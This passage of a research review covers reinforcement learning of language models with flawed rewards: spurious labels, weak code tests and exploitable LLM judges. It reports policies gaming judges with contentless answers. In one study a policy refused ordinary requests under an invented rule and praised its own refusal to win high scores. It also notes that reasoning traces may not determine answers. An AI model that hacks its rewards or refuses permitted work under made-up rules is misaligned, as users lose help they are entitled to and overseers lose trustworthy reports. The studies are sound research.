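Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using two other measures. To measure causal importance, they cut off the reasoning trace after each token and made the model answer at once. They then averaged how far the probability of its final answer given each shortened trace was from the probability given the full trace. A score of zero means the answer did not depend on the trace. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and had GPT-4o-mini infer it, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

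Qwen2.5-3B was trained with rule-based rewards on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. For 18, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote its reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without any reasoning. This did about 5 points better on average than training with reasoning on tasks where both measures had ended low, but training with reasoning did 18 points better on tasks where at least one measure had ended higher.

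The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues studied a model ten times larger on competition mathematics, where sound steps make a right answer much more likely. On a puzzle that a model can solve without its written steps, α and β are nearly equal, so rewarding right answers barely favors sound steps. The studies also measured different properties. A trace can contain a false step even if it is causally important and sufficient, and a trace without errors may have no influence on the answer.

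If a model's reasoning has little causal effect on its answer, even a perfectly accurate judge that reads the reasoning would be checking text that did not determine the answer.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, which they did on eight tasks with scores near zero, using 64 reasoning traces per task from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Causal importance then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which raised both and kept accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the trace, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such copies.

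Neither remedy checks that the steps are true. For logic problems, a program can do part of this checking. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a reward that scores the final answer and the submitted proofs separately, so that a correct answer does not earn credit for an unsupported proof. The program checks only the proofs and the stated verdicts, not the rest of the written reasoning.

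## Reinforcement learning experiments with wrong answers and weak tests

In 2025, several experiments suggested that a policy can learn almost as much from wrong rewards as from correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. The gain was about 24 points with labels that the researchers took to be wrong for every problem, and 29.1 points with rewards based on the reference answers.

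A random reward is equally likely to accept right and wrong answers, so its J is zero and it should in theory have no systematic effect. Researchers still disagree about how to explain the gains reported from random rewards in Qwen models. If such gains were general, developers could save most of the cost of accurate labels, but they often did not appear in Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

### Rival explanations for the random-reward gains

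Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write, even if the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and training with spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. If these solutions are right more often than the others, accuracy rises too.

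In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated upper bounds on this clipping effect and concluded that it is too small for the model to learn from directly. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy's most likely answers even more likely, which does not by itself improve accuracy. Random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models in their experiments, so a peculiarity of Qwen2.5-Math can't fully explain the gains. Gupta and Joshi classify the paper's explanation as one based on the model's strength.

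A third possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

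Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the model's training data. Training on these with correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards, which penalise correct answers, quickly damaged the model. This supports the contamination explanation, but the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. A habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long sums, so the experiment does not show that memorised answers account for the whole gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours the memorisation explanation, arguing that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to answers the model has stored.

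Part of the gain may not come from learning. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a question, sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent improvement only restored the score the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also found discrepancies between the scores reported in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised evaluations.

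*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on prompts made of random tokens. The final accuracy depended heavily on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper's explanation is that the prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

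Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They also note that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5-Math. In all the explanations, random rewards bring out something the model could already do or recite. A developer can check for this by training a second copy of the model with random rewards and testing both copies on problems newer than the model.

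### Wrong labels that were partly right

The experiment with wrong labels had a separate flaw. Shao and colleagues took the labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rejected answers to DeepScaleR problems, and Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those labels were correct.

Zhu and Kang removed these answers using GPT-5 Pro, Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. They checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand and added the mistakes they found to its instructions. The last sample suggests that the judge's true error rate is below about 3%. The LLM judge thus helped repair the ground truth, but it had references, and people checked samples of its verdicts.

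Zhu and Kang then trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the wrong labels, with correct labels, and with a reward given only for putting an answer in a box. Training with the wrong labels led to lower scores than training with correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American competition. The scores were no better than those from rewarding the box alone, and on some benchmarks they were worse.

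In the original experiment, models trained on the wrong labels scored only about 5 points lower on MATH-500 than models trained on the correct ones. Some of the labels meant to be wrong were actually correct, which may explain why the two sets of runs gave different results, although other details of the runs could also have contributed.

The average loss across the benchmarks rose with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. A loss of 1.5 points could easily be chance, but the steady decline as noise increases is harder to dismiss.

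The wrong labels also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. With one attempt per problem on MATH-500, the model trained on them did about as well as the untrained model, but it fell behind when both had several attempts. Across the benchmarks, it trailed the untrained model by up to 6.1 points. Its solutions were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct labels.

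Random labels had an even worse effect. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answers, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. One possible reason is that accidental matches were rare but had a large effect on training. If one solution in a group of 16 matches the label, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. The random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* were different because they ignored the answer altogether. Zhu and Kang's experiments therefore undermine the claim about wrong labels but don't explain the gains from random rewards.

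Changing the training algorithm did not make up for wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong. None beat the ordinary version by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels. One variant used Cai and colleagues' correction, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate. The correction assumes random errors, but the errors here depended on the problem.

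### What correcting real errors gained

Researchers deliberately created the wrong mathematics labels, so the results on BIRD are better evidence about ordinary datasets. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 database questions whose reference queries they had checked. They trained each model once with the original queries and once with the corrected ones. The reward depended on whether the model's query returned the same result as the reference query.

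Models trained on the corrected queries scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. The test set was a version of BIRD in which another group had corrected 161 of 498 questions, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain the gain. Cai and colleagues' correction again did not reliably help, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected queries.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that accurate references matter, because the errors were natural and the models included very large ones. It also suggests that careful checking can be practical, since the whole gain came from correcting 372 queries. But 62% of the original queries were wrong, and correcting a dataset with only a few percent wrong would probably help much less.

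### Wrong labels the policy can and cannot reach

A wrong label affects training only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such labels active and other wrong labels inactive. "Reachable" and "unreachable" would be clearer terms.

Suppose a policy writes eight solutions, of which three are correct and two give the same wrong answer. If the label is an answer the policy never gives, all eight get a reward of zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. If the label is the shared wrong answer, those two solutions each get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including the three correct ones, each get −0.58.

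Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and made between 10% and 90% of the labels wrong. They tested unreachable wrong labels, which were text the model was unlikely to write, and reachable ones, which were wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with and without a method for repairing labels during training. Before this training, the model scored 24.8.

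| Wrong labels | Unreachable | Unreachable, with repair | Reachable | Reachable, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The model gained more than 11 points with 90% unreachable labels, even though only 80 problems had a usable answer, but it ended below its starting score with 90% reachable labels. At 50%, the two kinds of label had similar effects on mathematics but clearly different effects on three benchmarks in other subjects, where the averages were 57.2 and 49.1. Some scores vary in ways that the share of wrong labels cannot explain, so small differences in the table mean little.

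The repair method, Online Label Refinement, relies on a pattern that Yang and colleagues saw early in training. The policy's most common answer became more accurate even on mislabelled problems, because what it learned from correctly labelled problems carried over. They prove that this happens, under certain assumptions, if the share of wrong labels is below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how much learning from a correctly labelled problem helps with a mislabelled one. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The proof also assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label.

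After a few passes through the data, the method replaces a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent over time and has also been the most common across all of training so far. In a run with half the labels wrong and reachable, more than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct. Dropping either condition lowered this accuracy by about 20 points.

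The method also worked with 4,000 problems, where it raised the mathematics average from 40.5 to 46.1 with unreachable labels and from 37.8 to 41.4 with reachable ones. Training on the policy's majority answers without any labels reached only 36.9 in the smaller experiment. So a set of labels that is half wrong still contains useful information. But when 90% of the labels were wrong, repair added only 1.2 points with unreachable labels and 3.4 with reachable ones.

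A repaired label is the policy's own answer, so it can't serve as an independent check. If the policy grows steadily more confident in a wrong answer, that answer can meet both conditions and replace a correct label. The method worked in these experiments because the policy usually grew more confident in correct answers. Yang and colleagues needed the true labels to know this.

### Weak tests for code

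Weak tests err differently, accepting some wrong programs but usually accepting correct ones too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how training on such tests affects a policy. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the outcome measure and success criterion before collecting the results.

The experiment used MBPP, which has about three tests per task, and an extended version that adds about 105 more per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks in ten runs of 400 updates each. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and the other five used only the extra tests. Zhang then used the extra tests to grade all the models on 292 tasks they had not trained on.

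The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

This result is less reassuring because the models learned little overall. Training with either set of tests raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval tasks. A gap of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain. The experiment rules out a large loss in small models over a short run, but it doesn't rule out a loss that would matter in a longer run.

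Zhang also checked whether the policy was learning to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely rose, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Runs of 800 updates with two other small models showed no increase either, though the check on one of them could have missed a modest rise.

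Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and found real bugs in about 48%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. For the other two models, the shares with real bugs were 45% and 63%, although Zhang checked the programs behind the 63% figure less thoroughly.

Developers can find most of the weak test suites before training. Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks with more such programs also had more wrongly rewarded programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks flagged by this check, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

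Based on where the errors occurred, repairing the worst 18 of the 250 suites would remove about half of these rewards, but Zhang did not repair the suites and train again to check. Some of the 18 rank among the worst because of faults in the extra tests, which would need repair too. At this scale, the repairs would mainly make the training reward more accurate, without noticeably improving the model.

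### Why the errors have different effects

The three kinds of error push the policy in different directions. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct, two make the same mistake and two make other mistakes. The table shows each solution's reward minus the group average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Verifier | Correct solutions | Common mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
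| No errors | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Flips each reward with a 20% chance (average) | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Wrong label that no solution matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label that matches the common mistake | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Weak test that misses the common mistake | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

Random flips weaken the reward signal, but correct answers still receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average. The flips also differ each time the policy tries the problem, so repeated training averages them out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers do not make random errors like these, because a rule-based program gives the same answer the same verdict every time.

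A wrong label that matches the policy's own mistake consistently rewards that mistake and penalises correct solutions. The harm is limited because each label directly affects only one problem, and mistakes on different problems may have little in common. But if most labels are wrong in this way, the policy has few correctly labelled problems to learn from.

A weak test rewards the common mistake and the correct solutions equally, so the update does not favour either. The update favours the mistake only when none of the passing programs is correct, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed. On hard tasks, where the policy rarely writes a correct program, a weak test would act more like a wrong label.

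Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 90% of the labels for Qwen and Llama models. Qwen tolerated this fairly well in mathematics. Once half the labels were wrong, however, Llama did worse in mathematics and Qwen did worse on graph problems, which are probably rare in its training data. The models that tolerated wrong labels poorly often wrote reasoning that did not support their answers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on explicit reasoning traces before reinforcement learning made it more tolerant.

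### Why the training reward does not reveal the problem

Developers would have had little warning from the training reward in these runs that labels were wrong. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones. The wrong labels were the original model's own mistakes, so the policy could match them easily. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve however many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising the labels.

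A verifier that makes the same mistakes as the policy therefore makes training look more successful than it is. To detect this, developers need problems outside the training set with answers or tests they trust. This trusted set can be small. Zhu and Kang detected the damage from faulty BIRD queries with 498 test questions that another group had checked. A test with the same kinds of error as the training data could have hidden much of that damage.

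## Reinforcement learning experiments with LLM judges

If an LLM judge wrongly accepts one kind of text, the policy can earn the reward on every problem by writing it, whereas a misprint in an answer key affects only one problem. Judges also accept correct answers that answer checkers reject, and developers have to weigh this gain against the risk.

### An answer checker with a judge behind it

A cautious way to use a judge is to consult it only about answers that a checker has rejected. *From Accuracy to Robustness* calls this a hybrid verifier and tests it in training. It works in three steps:

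1. Math-Verify compares the policy's final answer with the reference answer.
2. If they match, the solution earns the reward and the judge never sees it.
3. If they don't, a small language model receives both answers and decides whether they are equivalent. If it says yes, the solution earns the reward.

On DeepScaleR responses, adding the off-the-shelf judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to the checker raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. Some loss of precision is likely with this design because the hybrid keeps all of the checker's false positives and adds the judge's own.

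The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three datasets, using Math-Verify alone or with an LLM judge as a backup. For the two mathematics datasets, the table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. For WebInstruct, a general science dataset, it shows the score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Each score is from the run's best checkpoint.

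| Reward | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With off-the-shelf judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| With General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the researchers' fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Adding the off-the-shelf judge raised the score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about 26%. More training with Math-Verify alone did not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi report a similar gain, 2.6 to 2.8 points, from the small verifier that Xu and colleagues built to recheck rejected answers. That verifier lengthened each training step by only 6%.

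### Why the more accurate judge did worse

The researchers tried to improve the off-the-shelf judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But on DeepScaleR, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained with Math-Verify alone, and on the other two datasets it scored lower.

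To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. For about 450 updates on DeepScaleR, its grades stayed close to the training reward. Then the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades eventually fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to give answers with no mathematical content, which the judge accepted but Math-Verify rejected. The training reward and GPT-4o's grades also diverged after about 400 updates on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct.

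The accuracy test could not have predicted this. Its answers came from a model trying to solve the problems, so probably few or none were without content. A judge could therefore accept every answer without content and still score well. On DeepScaleR responses, the hybrid with the fine-tuned judge had 98.3% precision and 97.3% recall, almost the same as with the off-the-shelf judge.

During training, the policy generates the responses that the judge scores. Suppose it generates eight responses to a hard problem. Seven are real attempts with wrong answers, which the judge rejects, and the eighth has no content but the judge accepts it. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The same kind of empty response also works on other hard problems, so the updates from all of them reinforce the same behavior.

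The researchers also tested the judges directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. One kind fooled the judge 22% of the time before fine-tuning and 35% afterwards. Several kinds fooled the off-the-shelf judge more than 20% of the time, although no policy had exploited that judge in training. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to find these flaws. If so, one successful training run does not show that a judge is safe to use with a stronger policy.

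Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but not always. The deceptive answers fooled Qwen2.5-72B 1.2% of the time on average and the mathematics-specialised version of the same size 12.0% of the time. They hardly ever fooled xVerify-3B, a small model trained to give its verdict without writing any reasoning before it. With xVerify-3B in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge.

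### How often training collapses

Policies in other studies have also learned to produce outputs with no content. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 updates, mostly onto empty outputs. In another, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same short phrase. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that a policy can easily exploit judges not specially trained to grade mathematics.

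Measurements of how easily such text fools a judge vary widely. In figures cited by Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 81% of contentless responses, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. The rate for Qwen2.5-72B is far above the 1.2% that *From Accuracy to Robustness* found for the same model, probably because the studies used different prompts and deceptive texts. A low rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that a judge is robust.

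Developers can spot a collapse onto empty outputs by reading a few of them, and can use a simple program to reject outputs that contain no solution. Developers can also fine-tune the judge to reject texts known to fool it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, fine-tuning cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found texts that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

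Using ground truth only occasionally may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty verifier with a perfect one in arithmetic experiments. Using the perfect verifier every tenth update was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second update. Even then, the policy kept producing the text that triggered the faulty verifier's error.

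A judge's measured accuracy is a rough guide to whether training with it will help. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that scored 81% or less on the benchmark by Yan and colleagues made a policy worse than before training, and those that scored 92% or more improved it. Above that level, accuracy is a weaker guide. They note that one verifier was far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

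### Answers that rules cannot compare

The case for judges is much stronger when answers are complicated. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. These answers can be written in many equivalent forms. In one example, the rule-based checker failed to match −4ni with −4in, partly because the reference answer used a different typeface for the imaginary unit i.

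To compare verifiers on such answers, the researchers built Principia VerifyBench from 100 answers that Math-Verify accepted and o3 rejected, and 100 that o3 accepted and Math-Verify rejected. Two people checked each answer against the reference, and only the 168 cases on which they agreed were kept. Their verdicts matched o3's in 94% of these cases and Math-Verify's in 6%.

The test includes only answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, so the 6% does not measure Math-Verify's general accuracy. The reported precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly accepted 88 of the 168 answers and wrongly rejected 70. It hardly ever accepts a wrong answer on simpler mathematics, so complex expressions seem to cause a kind of error that developers would not expect. The test does not show how common this error is. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the people 95% of the time, and Qwen3-4B 92%.

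Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two datasets. DeepScaleR has mostly short answers, while their own Principia Collection has 248,748 problems with complex answers. The overall averages cover problems with complex answers, multiple-choice tests and AIME.

| Verifier | DeepScaleR: overall average | Principia: overall average | Principia: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
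| Before training | 13.3 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 | 5.5 |
| General-Verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 | 22.7 |

In training on DeepScaleR, the choice of verifier changed the overall average by less than 2 points. On the Principia Collection, policies trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier scored more than 15 points higher than those trained with Math-Verify. o3 graded the problems with complex answers, but AIME answers are whole numbers that need no judge, so the improvement on AIME shows that the policy learned more than how to get LLM judges to accept its answers.

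General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers, agreed with people on 83% of the Principia VerifyBench cases, but training with it made the policy worse. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. The policy's near-zero AIME score makes it plausible that it had learned to exploit the verifier, but they do not report checking for this. The same verifier had worked well as a second check after Math-Verify in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, where most answers were simpler.

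The reference answers in the Principia Collection are not ground truth. GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the dataset, including the problems, and answered each problem eight times. The researchers kept a problem if GPT-OSS-120B judged at least five of the eight answers equivalent. The policy's improvement on independent benchmarks shows that many of these references must be right, but a misconception in GPT-OSS-120B could affect the problem, the reference and the reward at once.

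### Judges without reference answers

In the same paper, Aggarwal and colleagues used judges as reward models, with and without reference answers. They call the method RLLM. Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and their main judge was Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it gives a score.

The judge was trained first, on 18,774 examples. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each of a set of problems, GPT-OSS-120B labelled them correct or wrong, and reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for reproducing those labels. The judge's scores then served as the reward for training the policy on 3,000 problems whose answers Math-Verify cannot reliably compare. The table gives the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions.

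| Source of the reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | – | 35.7 |
| General-Verifier | – | 37.7 |
| Best conventional reward model, which gives only a score | 36.1 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 | 43.2 |

The policy scored 35.2 before this training. Even on 3,000 problems whose answers Math-Verify can compare, the policy scored slightly higher when trained with the trained judge without references (41.2) than with Math-Verify and references (39.6). Each competition has only a few dozen problems, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap between Math-Verify and the best judges on hard-to-check answers is much larger.

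The trained judge was about 10 points more accurate on a fixed set of solutions when it had the reference, but the policies trained with and without the reference did equally well. The authors suggest that a judge can read the whole solution and notice faulty steps, which may partly make up for a missing reference.

These results depend on the judge being much stronger than the policy. The judge here was almost 19 times as large. When the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own solutions, the policy scored 37.8, no better than the 38.8 it scored with the untrained judge. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use.

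The solutions used to train the judge also had to come from the policy itself. Judges trained on another model's solutions gave 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the untrained Qwen3-32B. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that trained judges become specialised in the answers they have seen. GPT-OSS-120B apparently made the judge's training labels by comparing answers with references, so a judge that works without references may still have learned from them.

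Researchers are trying a similar approach for code. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that earlier reward models for programming generally didn't work as well as rewards from running the code, and that training with them was often unstable and led to reward hacking. It trains its own reward model on programs that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning.

Aggarwal and colleagues also applied RLLM to general instructions with no correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B compared pairs of its own responses, and training on these comparisons raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 39% to 49%. However, GPT-4o judged that test, and a policy can learn to mislead a judge it has never trained with.

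### Policies that mislead a stronger judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in a controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the gold standard for response quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, used the judges to train policies for up to 1,200 updates, and then had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' responses. The tasks were general instructions, such as writing an essay, rather than mathematics or coding problems.

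Some judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The table shows how well several of them agreed with the gold-standard judge before policy training (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement), and which judges gave the policies high scores at the end of training.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | High final scores from |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | training judge only |
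| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | training judge only |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | training judge only |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | both judges |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | both judges |

Policies exploited every judge that did not reason. A larger judge only delayed this, and penalising the policy for drifting from its starting model did not prevent it. The agreement scores again did not predict the outcome of training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but policies trained with it earned far higher gold-standard scores.

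Those high scores did not mean that the responses were good. The scores rose slowly at first, then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 updates. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses by one policy, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text praising the refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, but the judge still gave the responses high scores.

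The strategy also fooled a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85.2%. A version of the policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. The policies that started as Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

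The smaller judges were trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, so they may have learned its weaknesses as well as its standards. In that case, a policy that learned to exploit a small judge would also exploit the large one. Developers relying on GPT-OSS-120B to monitor training would have seen only improvement.

GPT-4o did detect the problem in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, but it had reference answers. Having a reference may also explain why xVerify-3B resisted exploitation without reasoning, while Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges were exploited. xVerify-3B only had to compare two answers, whereas the other judges had to assess a whole response without a reference. A judge that grades mathematical arguments without a reference is closer to Liu and colleagues' judges, although mistakes in mathematics are easier to demonstrate than faults in an essay.

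### Adding a critic to help a weak judge

If a judge is weaker than the policy, another strong model might point out errors the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

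The researchers used tests or hidden answers to determine which solutions were correct. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and wrong solutions.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 |
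| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without the critic, so the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points.

In the three pairings that improved, debate lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and left its false negative rate about the same. If debate did the same for the MATH-500 judge from the theory section, that judge's J would rise from 0.50 to about 0.6, and filtering with it would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by 3.2 to 3.6 instead of 2.5. This would be a useful gain, but many wrong solutions to hard problems would still pass the filter.

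In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic recognised correct solutions better than the judge did without any arguments, and that the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without testing it. In a sample of correct verdicts, GPT-OSS-20B had checked the solution itself 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% of the time in debates. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis.

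Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference, so developers could ask for a single critique and skip the rebuttals.

Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but did not train a policy on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debates as the source of reward and found that a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. Training with the weaker judge, a critic and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as training with a stronger judge and a critic alone. The weaker judge's verdicts were less accurate from the start, but their accuracy fell at a similar rate to the stronger judge's during training. The paper suggests that this rate may matter more than the starting accuracy. To measure it, developers need true labels for solutions that the policy writes at several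 points during training.

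## What is lost when only checkable problems are kept

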